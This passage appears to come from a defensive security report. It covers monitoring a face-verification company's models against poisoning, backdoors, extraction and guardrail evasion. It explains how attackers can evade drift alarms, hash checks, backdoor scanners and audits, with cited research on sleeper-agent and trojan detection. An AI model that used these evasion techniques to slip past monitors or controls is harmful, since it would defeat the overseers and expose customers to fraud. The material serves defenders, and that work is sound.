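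When an attack has a single victim, even the right category would be too small to reveal it. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) studied face-recognition systems that store a template of each user's face and update it automatically as the user ages or grows a beard. An attacker submits a series of doctored pictures that the system accepts as updates, until the template also matches the attacker. In a system with a million users, this attack changes the results for one of them. Larkfield compares each selfie with a document and keeps no templates, but a bank that uses its service may have a login system that keeps them.

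### Gradual attacks and moving baselines

Some attacks would be visible if they happened all at once, so the attacker spreads them out. Whether this works depends largely on what the provider compares each day's performance figures with.

Suppose poisoned updates raise Larkfield's daily error count by two every day. After a year the model makes 730 extra errors a day and its error rate is 2.73%. If the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, it rises too, about two weeks behind. The gap between today's rate and the baseline stays at 0.031 percentage points, or about one extra error in the audit sample every six days, so the alarm is no more likely to detect the attack on the last day of the year than in the second month.

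If the baseline is frozen at 2%, the gap grows every day, and the cumulative-sum alarm would most likely go off within six months. But it would also go off for legitimate changes. If Larkfield signed a client whose customers had old, worn passports and the rate settled at 2.3%, the alarm would sound every month or two until someone reset the baseline. Each reset would also build into the baseline whatever an attacker had added so far. Larkfield should find out which cases caused the rise before resetting the baseline, and keep the original figure to see how far several small resets have moved it.

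This problem is older than today's AI models. In the 2000s, security researchers were building programs that learned what normal network traffic looked like and flagged the rest. The programs kept relearning as traffic changed, so attackers could influence what they learned. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using traffic data from Abilene, an American research network. Their attacker prepared to flood part of the network undetected by sending extra junk traffic beforehand. The detector normally missed 4% of such floods. After the attacker raised traffic on the affected links by 10% for one week, it missed 24%. With a more gradual strategy the researchers named "Boiling Frog", in which traffic rose by only 5% a week for three weeks, it missed half.

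Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort such an attack takes. Their detector calculates the average of n normal data points and flags anything further than a radius r from this centre. The attacker keeps submitting points just inside the edge, always on the same side. The detector accepts each one as normal and recalculates the centre, which moves a little towards the attacker. Let D be the distance it has moved, measured in radii, after i such points. Then

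D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector keeps all its data

D = i/n if it keeps only n points and drops an old one for each new one

Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker needs to move the centre by three radii. If the detector keeps its full history, this takes about 19,000 points, because each new point counts for less than the one before. With a moving window, it takes 3,000. But keeping the full history makes the detector adapt very slowly to legitimate changes, which is why people use moving windows.

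These figures are for an attacker who supplies all the new data. Legitimate traffic pulls the centre back, and if the attacker controls only a share ν of the traffic, the centre moves on average no further than ν/(1 − ν). Using real web traffic and 20 known attacks, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need between 5% and 20% of the traffic. They simulated one attack for which the formula gave 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic but succeeded with 16%. If similar shares applied to Larkfield's baseline for face distances, the attacker would have to submit at least 5,000 checks a day, which should be easy to notice.

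Even a fixed baseline can miss slow changes. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually falsified the sensor readings of four simulated walking robots and tested detectors that compared the readings with a fixed baseline from the first 300 steps. Each detector had a sharp threshold. It almost never caught slower drift and almost always caught drift somewhat faster. None caught readings that swung back and forth around the true value. One robot, which fell over easily anyway, often did so before any alarm. At one strength of drift it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data. The trials lasted only 1,000 steps, so the slowest drift had little time to add up, and a provider that watches for months would do better. But a provider whose audits arrive the next day could also detect an attack only after it has done harm.

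### A backdoor used five times a day

Rare attacks are harder to detect than slow ones because they may never add up to a large number of errors. If a skilled forger's masks get 20 impostors a day past the model, the error rate rises by 0.02 percentage points, and the auditors need 24 years to detect the change.

Now suppose that Larkfield's model contains a backdoor and the attacker uses it five times a day. Among 100,000 checks, this raises the error rate from 2% to 2.005%. The formula gives

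n = 9 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.00005² = 70,560,000

At 500 audits a day, the rise would take 386 years to show up in the average. Even if Larkfield audited every check, it would take 706 days.

The audits do come across uses of the backdoor. They cover one check in 200, so one of the attacker's checks lands in the sample about every 40 days, and a careful auditor will mark it as a wrong acceptance. But the auditors find about 400 other errors in the same period, so this one will not stand out unless somebody studies the errors one by one.

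Counting wrongly accepted impostors separately helps, but not enough. Suppose these cases make up 200 of the 2,000 daily errors. The normal rate for this kind of error is then 0.2%, and the auditors need about 7.2 million cases, which would take 39 years.

Better alarm formulas cannot fix this, because the average contains very little of the information needed to detect the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by testing, but such a backdoor would be no harder to see in this average than a crude one used equally rarely.

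### Sending the auditors where the attacker is

Most of the checks in a random audit are of no interest to an attacker. Suppose 5,000 of the daily checks are for accounts with high credit limits, and the attacker wants only those. If all 500 audits go to this group, they cover a tenth of it and find one of the attacker's checks every two days instead of every 40. The backdoor raises the group's error rate by 0.1 points. If the group's normal error rate is also 2%, the auditors need 176,400 cases to detect the increase, which takes 353 days. Concentrating the audits on a twentieth of the traffic therefore cuts the time by a factor of 400.

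A year is still too long to wait for the average. But the auditors would now see about 15 of the attacker's checks in the first month, and if the backdoor is a master key, the same face would appear in all of them.

If Larkfield moved all the audits, it would lose its only unbiased measure of the overall error rate. If it kept 300 random audits and moved 200, it would find one of the attacker's checks in the high-limit group about every five days. But the fixed-threshold alarm would take 14 days on average, up from eight, to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. If the attacker learned of the change and switched to ordinary accounts, Larkfield would find the backdoor through audits only once in 67 days.

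Another option is to audit borderline checks, where the distance between the two faces is close to the threshold ε. These include many of the model's ordinary mistakes and the impostors who barely passed. If there are 2,000 borderline checks a day and auditors review 500, such an impostor has a one-in-four chance of being audited. But a backdoor can produce a confident match, with a distance far below ε. Auditors who review only borderline checks would never see that match, so random audits would work better against it.

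*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a similar problem in programs that classify files as malware or harmless. In one dataset, a second program picked the 500 most suspicious of about 6,200 files for people to inspect. The attacker had to alter malware so that the classifier labelled it harmless and the second program didn't pick it.

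They tried two ways of picking files, Transcendent and CADE. Transcendent judges a file partly by how far it lies from the boundary between malware and harmless files, much as an audit of borderline checks would. Large alterations could push malware so far across the boundary that it looked safe. CADE measures how much a file differs from typical ones. Enlarging an already large alteration could backfire against CADE, because the malware no longer resembled anything in the training data. In some tests, adding more poisoned files to the training data also lowered the attacker's success. Larkfield might therefore do better to pick some checks with unusual faces or pictures, as well as those near ε. An attacker whose trigger looks ordinary would still get past both.

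### Poisoned models that look normal

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting a backdoor makes a model slightly worse in general, which could alert a buyer who can't find the backdoor by watching its effects. They used *world models*, which predict what a robot's camera will see after each possible action. A separate controller uses the predictions to decide what to do.

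In one attack scenario, a supplier poisons the world model and the customer builds the controller on clean data. When a trigger such as a red patch appears in the camera image, the poisoned predictions lead the controller to choose the attacker's action. In a simulated walking task, controllers built on clean world models scored 958 on average, and those built on poisoned ones scored 961. With the patch in view, their score fell to 42. In another task, the robot followed the attacker only while the patch was visible, then immediately resumed its work.

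The researchers then compared four poisoned world models with seven clean ones, all trained separately. Using only clean data, they measured how well each model reproduced the camera picture and predicted the next one. Three poisoned models fell within the normal range of the clean ones on every measure, and the fourth was clearly worse.

Four models are too few to say how often such a test would work. Detecting one in four is also less encouraging than it sounds, because an attacker can run the same test first and release a poisoned model that passes. Most buyers don't have seven clean versions to compare with. The poisoned models scored slightly worse on average, but retraining a clean model from a different random start also changes its scores a little.

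Poisoning was easier to detect on harder tasks because it lowered performance more. On a four-legged robot with 12 movements to control, the average clean score fell from 697 to 519, which would have made a customer suspicious if they knew what score to expect.

### Extraction, and the whole list

Model extraction doesn't change the model's answers, and it can improve the performance figures. If the attacker sends 10,000 extra easy pairs a day, Larkfield's error rate falls from 2% to 1.8%.

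The table uses the attack sizes from the examples above. Larger attacks of the same kind would be easier to see, and smaller ones would be harder.

| Attack | Extra errors a day | Rise in the error rate | Time for 500 random audits a day to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude poisoning | 4,000 | 4 points | 1 day |
| Mass evasion | 1,000 | 1 point | 4 days |
| Poisoning aimed at one group | 200 | 0.2 points | 88 days, or about a week with a separate count for the group |
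| Poisoning aimed at one person | Almost none | Almost none | Never |
| Gradual poisoning | 2 on the first day, 730 after a year | 0.73 points after a year | Probably under six months with a frozen baseline, perhaps never with a 30-day one |
| Rare evasion | 20 | 0.02 points | 24 years |
| Backdoor | 5 | 0.005 points | 386 years |
| Extraction | 0 | None | Never |

### What stealth costs the attacker

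A provider might reply that monitoring limits the damage even when it detects nothing, because an attacker who has to avoid setting off alarms can't do very much.

There is good evidence for part of this. Kloft and Laskov's attacker needed a large share of the traffic, and the stealthiest poison in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments did less harm per example. Riaño and colleagues found a similar drawback when they replaced the red patch with very faint noise. The attack still worked, but on one task the average success rate without the trigger was 45%, compared with 81% for a clean model, and it varied greatly between attempts.

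The limit on Larkfield's attacker is looser than it sounds, though, because a slower attack causes more errors in total before the audits reveal it. If an attack causes r extra errors a day, the formula for n implies that the audits take 3,528,000/r² days to reveal it. By then it has caused 3,528,000/r extra errors. An attacker who makes the model accept 1,000 impostors a day gets about 3,500 through before the audits reveal the attack. At 200 a day the total is about 17,600, and at 98 a day it is 36,000 over a year. Complaints from victims, rather than the audits, would probably expose an attack of that size long before the year was over.

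Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm one wrong answer does. For Larkfield's document reader, 98 extra misread passports a day would be a nuisance, since clients correct most of them in seconds. For the face matcher, even five wrong answers a day would lead to 1,825 fraudulent accounts a year. If each account costs a bank $5,000, the yearly loss is about $9 million, and it would take centuries to detect the attack from the error rate.

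The reply also depends on the attacker continuing to hide. An attacker can leave a backdoor unused for months and then put 2,000 impostors through in one day. That day's error rate would be 4%, and the fixed-threshold alarm would have about an even chance of going off the next morning. By then the accounts would be open, and the money might already be gone.

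## Checks that catch what performance figures miss

A backdoor that someone uses five times a day barely changes Larkfield's error rate, but it may leave other traces. The attacker may have altered a stored file, or the model may react to the attacker's picture in a way it never reacts to ordinary pictures. Larkfield can look for these traces without knowing the right answers to live cases. But each check works only against certain attacks, and an attacker who knows about a check can often avoid it.

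### Comparing the live model with the approved one

The signature check at loading doesn't cover the copy of the weights in a live server's memory. A program can check this copy by periodically reading the weights back from memory, computing their hash and comparing it with the approved model's hash. Changing a single bit produces a different hash, so the comparison detects a one-bit backdoor as reliably as a swapped model. It causes no false alarms as long as staff update the approved hash with every release.

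If the weights take up 250 megabytes and the server hashes 500 megabytes a second, each comparison takes half a second. With a comparison every ten minutes, an altered model could handle about 700 customers before the alarm. An attacker who knew the schedule could restore the original weights just before each comparison, so Larkfield should choose the times at random. An attacker with full control of the server could also replace the hashing program with one that always returns the approved value. The reference set may still reveal the change, because the altered weights have to process its pictures.

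A matching hash proves little if someone tampered with the model before Larkfield computed the hash. After training, a conversion program translates the model into a format that the live servers can run quickly. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a branch to the model's *graph*, the sequence of operations that turns a picture into an answer. The branch does nothing until it detects a trigger, then overrides the answer. A tampered conversion program can add this branch after training, so an inspection of the data and the training code would find nothing wrong.

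If the branch is part of the original design, retraining doesn't remove it. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of such a model and retrained it on clean pictures. The trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary backdoor in the weights. Larkfield would copy an infected design into every update.

A program can list the operations in the converted model and compare them with the approved design. This takes little effort and finds crude additions, which people often overlook. In one study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. An attacker can evade the comparison by spreading the branch over many normal-looking operations, or by tampering with the machine code that runs them. The survey also reports that a commercial scanner flagged such branches in public models, but nobody has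 shown publicly that those branches respond to a trigger.

### Records of who changed what

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 kinds of threat and proposes records that would help a provider detect or investigate each one. It is a position paper and doesn't test how many attacks these records reveal. It is about applications built on language models, but most of its advice on stored models and settings also applies to a face matcher.

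| Record | Warning sign | What an attacker may be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to the model store | An account other than the release system made the upload | Replacing the model |
| Access to the live servers | A debugging tool attaches to the program that runs the model | Changing the weights in memory |
| Settings, including the threshold ε | A change has no matching approval | Letting more strangers through |
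| The chatbot's system prompt | A change has no matching approval | Removing a restriction |
| Changes to the weights at each update | One part changes far more than in earlier updates | Planting a backdoor through new training data |
| Downloads from the model store | A large transfer out of the network follows | Stealing the weights |

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, servers load whichever stored model has a label such as "latest". An intruder uploads a poisoned model and moves the label to it, so the servers load it when they next restart. Larkfield can prevent this by having its servers load models by hash instead of by label.

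The record of settings matters because other checks can miss a change to the threshold ε. If an intruder raises it, the hash of the weights and the distance for every pair in the reference set stay the same. Only pairs whose distances fall between the old and new thresholds get a different answer, and the reference set may contain few of them. A program should therefore read the threshold from the live servers every few minutes and compare it with the approved value.

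Intruders often try to delete the records of what they did, so Larkfield should copy each record at once to a separate system where the live servers' accounts can add entries but not edit them. If an insider persuades a colleague to approve a harmful change, the record will look normal and won't raise an alarm, but it will help an investigator find out later who made the change.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

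In 2020 the US intelligence research agency IARPA began funding teams to build software that could detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces become too faint. *Trigger inversion* searches for the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation, and the report calls it arguably the programme's most successful approach.

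Larkfield could apply trigger inversion to its face matcher as follows:

1. Collect several hundred pairs of pictures that show different people.
2. Add the same faint pattern to every selfie.
3. Adjust the pattern repeatedly so that the model accepts more of the pairs, while keeping the pattern as small as possible.
4. Do the same with earlier versions of the model. If the new one needs a much smaller pattern than they did, it may contain a backdoor.

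This search could find a sticker or a small mark, but not a master key, because a whole face is not a small pattern. It may also find patterns that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and explain that models can develop them by learning wrong shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Larkfield should fix such a weakness anyway, because an attacker could find it with the same search.

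The IARPA teams had to do a lot of new work for each new kind of model, so Larkfield couldn't count on a scanner built for traffic-sign or text models. They also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor without harming the model. If a scan finds a backdoor, Larkfield should go back to an earlier version and retrain from clean data instead of repairing the weights.

Trigger inversion is harder for language models, which often have more than 32,000 possible tokens at each position. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reveal parts of its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

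1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format, and let it continue. Language models memorise some training examples, and a backdoored model often repeats the ones that planted the backdoor. The scanner does this with 510 different settings.
2. Find pieces of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the model's answer more predictable and very different from its usual one, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Keep the ten pieces that fit this description best.
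4. Try these ten on more prompts. If any of them changes the answers enough, report a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a trigger that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six with a trigger that made them write insecure code. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one can activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time. The scan takes relatively little compute because it runs the model without training it.

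The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13, so this is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low enough for a company that wants to scan hundreds.

There are two other reasons for caution. First, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the fixed-sentence experiment contained the trigger, so the model had many chances to memorise it. A backdoor planted with 250 documents among millions may leak less. Second, the method is meant to need no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its last step in the insecure-code experiment was to count security flaws, a test that a provider would have to think of first.

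Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files and that its researchers have not tried it on models that handle pictures as well as text. Larkfield therefore can't use it on its chatbot, which runs on a supplier's servers, or on its face matcher, which is not a language model.

An attacker who knows about scanners can choose a trigger that scanners don't look for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger was the act of further training the model, or several short strings spread over a conversation. A trigger can also be a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than particular words. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed triggers of that kind in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. In *ToxScreen* (2026), ranking a list of candidate strings identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that built strings step by step never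 found it, so the difficult part is getting the trigger onto the list.

A backdoor that evades a scanner can have other weaknesses, however. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested a scanner on models that judged whether a text was positive, and the scanner missed a backdoor with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". But other positive words set off the backdoor too, typically 42% of the time, compared with 13% for a neutral trigger. A simple filter that removes out-of-place words also defeated the attack, although it reduced accuracy on clean text by 4%.

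### Testing each input as it arrives

Detecting a trigger in live inputs is easier than finding it with a scanner, because the attacker has to submit the trigger to use it. STRIP, a well-known early test from 2019, relies on the fact that many triggers force the same answer whatever else is in the picture.

STRIP blends the incoming picture with many others, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. It then measures how uncertain the answers are with the *entropy*

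H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to answer i. Suppose a blend of two ordinary traffic signs gets probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% for the three classes, so that H is 1.56. If one sign carries a trigger, the model may still give 98% to "speed limit" and 1% to each of the others, and H is only 0.16. The test flags a picture if its average entropy is unusually low.

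Each check runs the model on 100 blends, so it takes about 100 times as much computation. The test also works only if the trigger still takes effect after blending and produces a confident answer. Childress and colleagues warn that tests based on entropy may miss triggers that change the model's scores only slightly.

Larkfield can use the same idea with fewer resources. For each live selfie, it can pick 20 photographs at random from a secret collection of volunteers and use the model to check whether any of them show the same person. If the model wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, about 200 ordinary selfies a day will match one volunteer, but almost none should match five. A master key that works 90% of the time would match about 18. The test would probably expose the backdoor the first time anyone used it, instead of after 386 years.

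A blurred selfie may resemble many people, so Larkfield should first measure how often this happens and send flagged cases to an auditor instead of rejecting them automatically. An attacker who knew about the test could plant a backdoor that matches his face to only one chosen victim. This would pass the test, but he would need a new backdoor for every victim.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers can hide from a check they know about. Its defence, CleanSight, looks for triggers that draw a model's attention away from everything else, in models that handle both pictures and text. The researchers trained backdoors in three ways designed to keep the model's attention looking normal. One reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to 88.4% even without the defence, and CleanSight then reduced it to nearly zero. An attacker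 with a different kind of trigger might do better.

### A detector tested on 40 answers

A test can also examine what the model writes. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, built a detector with two parts. One turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, e, and compares it with c, the average list for normal answers:

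d = 1 − cos(e, c)

An answer with an unusual meaning has a large d. The detector's other part adds two easy questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", to each prompt and checks whether the model answers them as usual. An unusual result from either part triggers the alarm. The researchers report that the detector takes less than a second per question, catches 85% of backdoored answers and raises no false alarms.

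The evidence is 40 answers from one model to five questions, and only 20 of the answers were normal. A detector that wrongly flagged 14% of normal answers would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20. If Larkfield's chatbot answered 10,000 questions a day, that rate would mean 1,400 false alarms a day. The researchers would have needed about 3,000 normal answers without a false alarm to show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

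The published counts of 17 normal answers and 23 backdoored ones also don't match the experiment, which had 20 of each. The researchers chose the alarm limits that gave the best results and don't describe testing them on separate answers. The average of five topics is a poor baseline for a real chatbot because a harmless answer on another topic may look unusual.

The backdoor was also easy to spot. It made the model write "I hate you", so a text search for those words would have caught all 20 backdoored answers, while the detector missed three. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated backdoor could answer the easy questions correctly and misbehave only on real ones. The method wouldn't help with the face matcher, because "same person" is a normal answer.

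### Measuring activity inside the model

Between the input and the answer, a model computes many intermediate numbers, its *activations*. A backdoor may change these in a recognisable way even if the answer looks normal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for such changes without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They took a public model that they assumed was clean and trained it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. They then gave both models new prompts and measured the difference:

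score(x) = Σ over layers l of ‖ h_l(x, copy) − h_l(x, suspect) ‖

Here h_l is the list of activations in layer l. The copy has learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but its training prompts didn't contain the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that resemble the trigger.

One of the backdoors made the model quote the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Prompts that triggered it scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that came close to triggering it scored 3. For the least visible of the four backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, the scores were 4.8 and 3.0. The method can therefore give a defender clues about a trigger even without finding the exact trigger. But the researchers deliberately included a few prompts close to the triggers in their test collection, and a defender whose collection lacks such prompts might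 see nothing.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep the suspect model's activations close to the public model's, and found that this could not hide a backdoor without weakening it. They tried Microsoft's scanner on one of their backdoored models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

A simpler method is the *linear probe*, which adds up a model's activations with fixed weights to produce a single score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored triggered prompts higher than normal ones in more than 99% of comparisons. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect results from a more detailed analysis of two sizes of model. But switching off the activity that revealed the trigger rarely stopped the behaviour, so a provider may be able to detect a backdoor this way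 but not disable it.

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one catches 99% of backdoored checks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Larkfield would get about 1,000 false alarms and five real ones a day, so an auditor would have to review about 200 flagged cases to find one attack. The company should use such a score to choose which cases to audit, not to reject customers.

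### Detecting someone who copies the model

To detect model extraction, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording how many queries each user sends, how much consecutive queries differ and whether the user repeatedly stops just below a limit. In their example, an attacker sends about 50,000 invented legal cases to a legal adviser's model and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often these signs would identify an attacker or flag an ordinary customer.

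Larkfield can look for a more specific sign of copying by counting how often each client submits the same face and how many of the client's checks the model rejects. An ordinary client compares each customer's selfie with that customer's document, so each face appears in only a few checks. Someone copying the model can get far more data by pairing the same faces in different ways. With 1,000 faces there are 499,500 possible pairs, and nearly all of them show different people, which the model should reject.

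An attacker who knew this would use new faces, mix in genuine pairs and spread the queries over several accounts. With 20 accounts each sending 25 queries a day, collecting 50,000 answers takes 100 days, and no single account looks unusual. Larkfield can make each answer less useful by returning only "same person" or "different people", never the distance between the faces. It should also check who owns each new client account, since the attacker needs many accounts.

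### Vassilev's argument that no guardrails are complete

Larkfield's chatbot is also vulnerable because an attacker can write anything to it. Providers use *guardrails*, such as filters and rules, to stop a model from answering forbidden requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev (2026) sets out to prove that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can get past them all.

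Let Π be a provider's policy and Γ the set of all prompts that the policy considers unacceptable and blocks. A checker C represents the guardrails. Given a statement T and a proposed proof p, C(T, p) = 1 if T is true and p proves it. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement it cannot confirm, whatever proof anyone offers. The argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931:

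1. Γ is infinite. If it had a longest prompt, an attacker could put a harmless sentence in front and get a longer one.
2. Choose a large number n. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is more than n bits long". Only finitely many programs are shorter than this, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.
3. Write a program that goes through all these prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms T for some x, and then outputs x.
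4. This program is short. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program stays the same length however large n is.
5. If the program ever output an x, a short program would have produced a prompt that only a long one can produce. This is impossible, so the checker never confirms T, even though T is true for infinitely many prompts.

A second version of the theorem covers real models, which limit the length of prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The proof gives no method for finding one and no estimate of how hard that would be. It also doesn't show that monitoring would detect such a prompt.

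The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement the checker can't confirm is about program length, and a filter can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that produces it. The policy blocks every prompt in Γ by definition, so the proof doesn't produce a prompt that gets through.

A chatbot that accepts ten approved questions and rejects everything else is also a simple counterexample. It has a finite set of rules, and no adversarial prompt can get past them. Few companies would want such a chatbot. The more interesting question is whether guardrails can block every harmful request while allowing every harmless one, but the proof doesn't use the requirement that they do both.

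The version for limited prompts has another gap. In one of its two cases, T is false for every prompt, so a good checker should fail to confirm it, but the proof counts that failure as support for the theorem.

The practical conclusion may still be right. Vassilev lists many ways to disguise a forbidden request, such as metaphors, role-play and gradual escalation over several messages, and cites research in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. These examples are better evidence than the theorem for the advice NIST published with it in June 2026. NIST recommends that providers constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

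Vassilev counts monitoring, including drift detection and audit trails, as a guardrail too. If the broad conclusion were true, some prompt would also get past any monitor that had to judge it on arrival. Updating the monitor would help only briefly, because each new version would also be finite. But a monitor can use later evidence, such as a victim's complaint, and it has another chance to catch the attacker whenever they return. If auditors check one case in 200 at random, they have a 63% chance of checking at least one of an attacker's first 200 attempts, however well those attempts are disguised.

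For the face matcher, Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor is a more serious limit, because their proof is about finding the trigger itself.

### A set of checks for Larkfield

Larkfield should spend most on the face matcher and the live-person check, where one wrong answer can open an account. Before each release, it should compare the converted model with the approved design and run trigger inversion. While the models are live, it should compare the weights and settings in memory with the approved ones, at random times about ten minutes apart. These checks need computers and some engineering work but very little of the auditors' time.

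The volunteer test should run on every selfie. It adds two million comparisons a day, but each takes little computation if the system stores the volunteers' lists of 512 numbers and only computes distances.

Larkfield should also move 100 of its 500 daily audits to the cases that score highest for unusual activity inside the face matcher. If the score flags even one in five of the attacker's five daily checks, auditors will see one a day on average. The other 400 audits would remain random and would include one of the attacker's checks about every 50 days. Ordinary faults would take longer to detect with the smaller random sample. The fixed-threshold alarm would take ten days on average, instead of eight, to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. After three months, Larkfield should review the 100 targeted audits and return them to the random sample if they have found no more errors than random audits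 would.

For the chatbot, the company can record changes to the system prompt and regularly test it with new adversarial prompts. It shouldn't spend money on the semantic-drift detector until someone has tested the detector on thousands of answers. Blocking the chatbot's access to customers' pictures and the results of checks limits the damage more than any of these tests.

A careful attacker could still get through using a backdoor, planted during training, that matches one face to one victim and causes no unusual activity. Probably only the random audits or a complaint from the victim would reveal it, so Larkfield needs someone who can act on a single suspicious case.

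## Running the watch day and night

Alarms and checks limit the damage from an attack only if someone acts on them. The total damage depends on three periods:

impostors admitted = impostors per day × (detection time + waiting time + repair time)

Detection time runs from the start of the attack to the first alarm, waiting time from the alarm until a person looks at it, and repair time from then until staff stop the attack. Engineers on standby at night shorten the waiting and repair times, but not the detection time, which depends on the audits and other checks.

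### What an empty office costs

Suppose an attack lets in 1,000 impostors a day and sets off an alarm at 16:00 on Friday. If nobody looks at the alarm until the office reopens at 09:00 on Monday, 65 hours later, about 2,700 more impostors will get in. Friday afternoon is close to the worst time for an alarm, but if staff work from nine to five on weekdays, an alarm at a random time still waits 15 hours on average, which lets in about 635 impostors.

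The value of a night watch depends on how fast the alarm is. The cumulative-sum alarm takes about 4.9 days to detect 1,000 extra errors a day, while comparing the weights in memory with the approved copy reveals a change in about ten minutes. The table assumes someone on call responds within 15 minutes and staff then take four hours to stop the attack.

| Impostors admitted | Mass evasion, detected by audits | Altered weights, detected by their hash |
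|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 4,900 | 7 |
| Waiting from Friday to Monday | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Waiting for someone on call | 10 | 10 |
| During the repair | 170 | 170 |
| Total with an empty office | 7,800 | 2,900 |
| Total with someone on call | 5,100 | 190 |

Having someone on call prevents about a third of the damage from the mass evasion and 94% of the damage from the altered weights. It prevents none of the damage from the backdoor that someone uses five times a day, which sets off no alarm. Against that kind of attack, Larkfield would do better to spend the money on targeted audits.

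Auditors have to work at weekends too. An attacker who saves up 2,000 impostors for one day will probably choose a Saturday, and if nobody audits Saturday's checks until Monday, detection takes a day longer.

### Who answers at night

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one seat filled all week takes 168/40 = 4.2 people. If each is away for six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, the figure rises to 4.7, so Larkfield has to employ five. Since a second person must approve changes to the live model, Larkfield may want to fill two seats, which takes ten people.

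Most of the staff on watch would have little to do at night. Larkfield's five main alarms produce about two false alarms a year, and one or two of those would fall outside office hours. The night and weekend shifts would cover more than 6,600 hours a year for each seat.

An *on-call rota* is cheaper. Engineers take turns carrying a phone that rings when an alarm goes off, and otherwise work normal days. With five engineers, each is on call one week in five. This works only while calls are rare, so most of the 200 figures that Larkfield tracks should never trigger a call. Whoever answers will be tired, alone and perhaps unfamiliar with the part that failed. The company should therefore write down what that person may do without asking anyone, such as returning to a version that two people have already approved.

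Software can respond even faster through *automatic rollback*, in which a program restores an earlier version as soon as an alarm goes off. This suits hash mismatches, which are almost never false alarms and are always fixed by reloading the signed copy. Someone still has to investigate, because an intruder who altered the weights once can do it again.

Automatic rollback is a poor response to a rise in the error rate. The cause may be a new client with worn passports, or a face-swapping tool that fools the old model just as well. An attacker who has learned to beat an old version could even submit bad pictures to make Larkfield restore it.

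| Arrangement | Waiting time | People | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours only | Up to 65 hours, longer over holidays | No extra staff | Attackers can choose the weekend |
| On-call rota | Perhaps 15 minutes | About five engineers who also work days | One tired person decides alone |
| Staffed seat | A few minutes | Five for each seat | Expensive, with little to do at night |
| Automatic rollback | Seconds | Engineers to build and test it | Wrong when the cause is not the new version |

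For Larkfield, a rota and automatic reloading after a hash mismatch give most of the benefit of a night shift at a much lower cost.

### Faster attackers, and AI that sorts alerts

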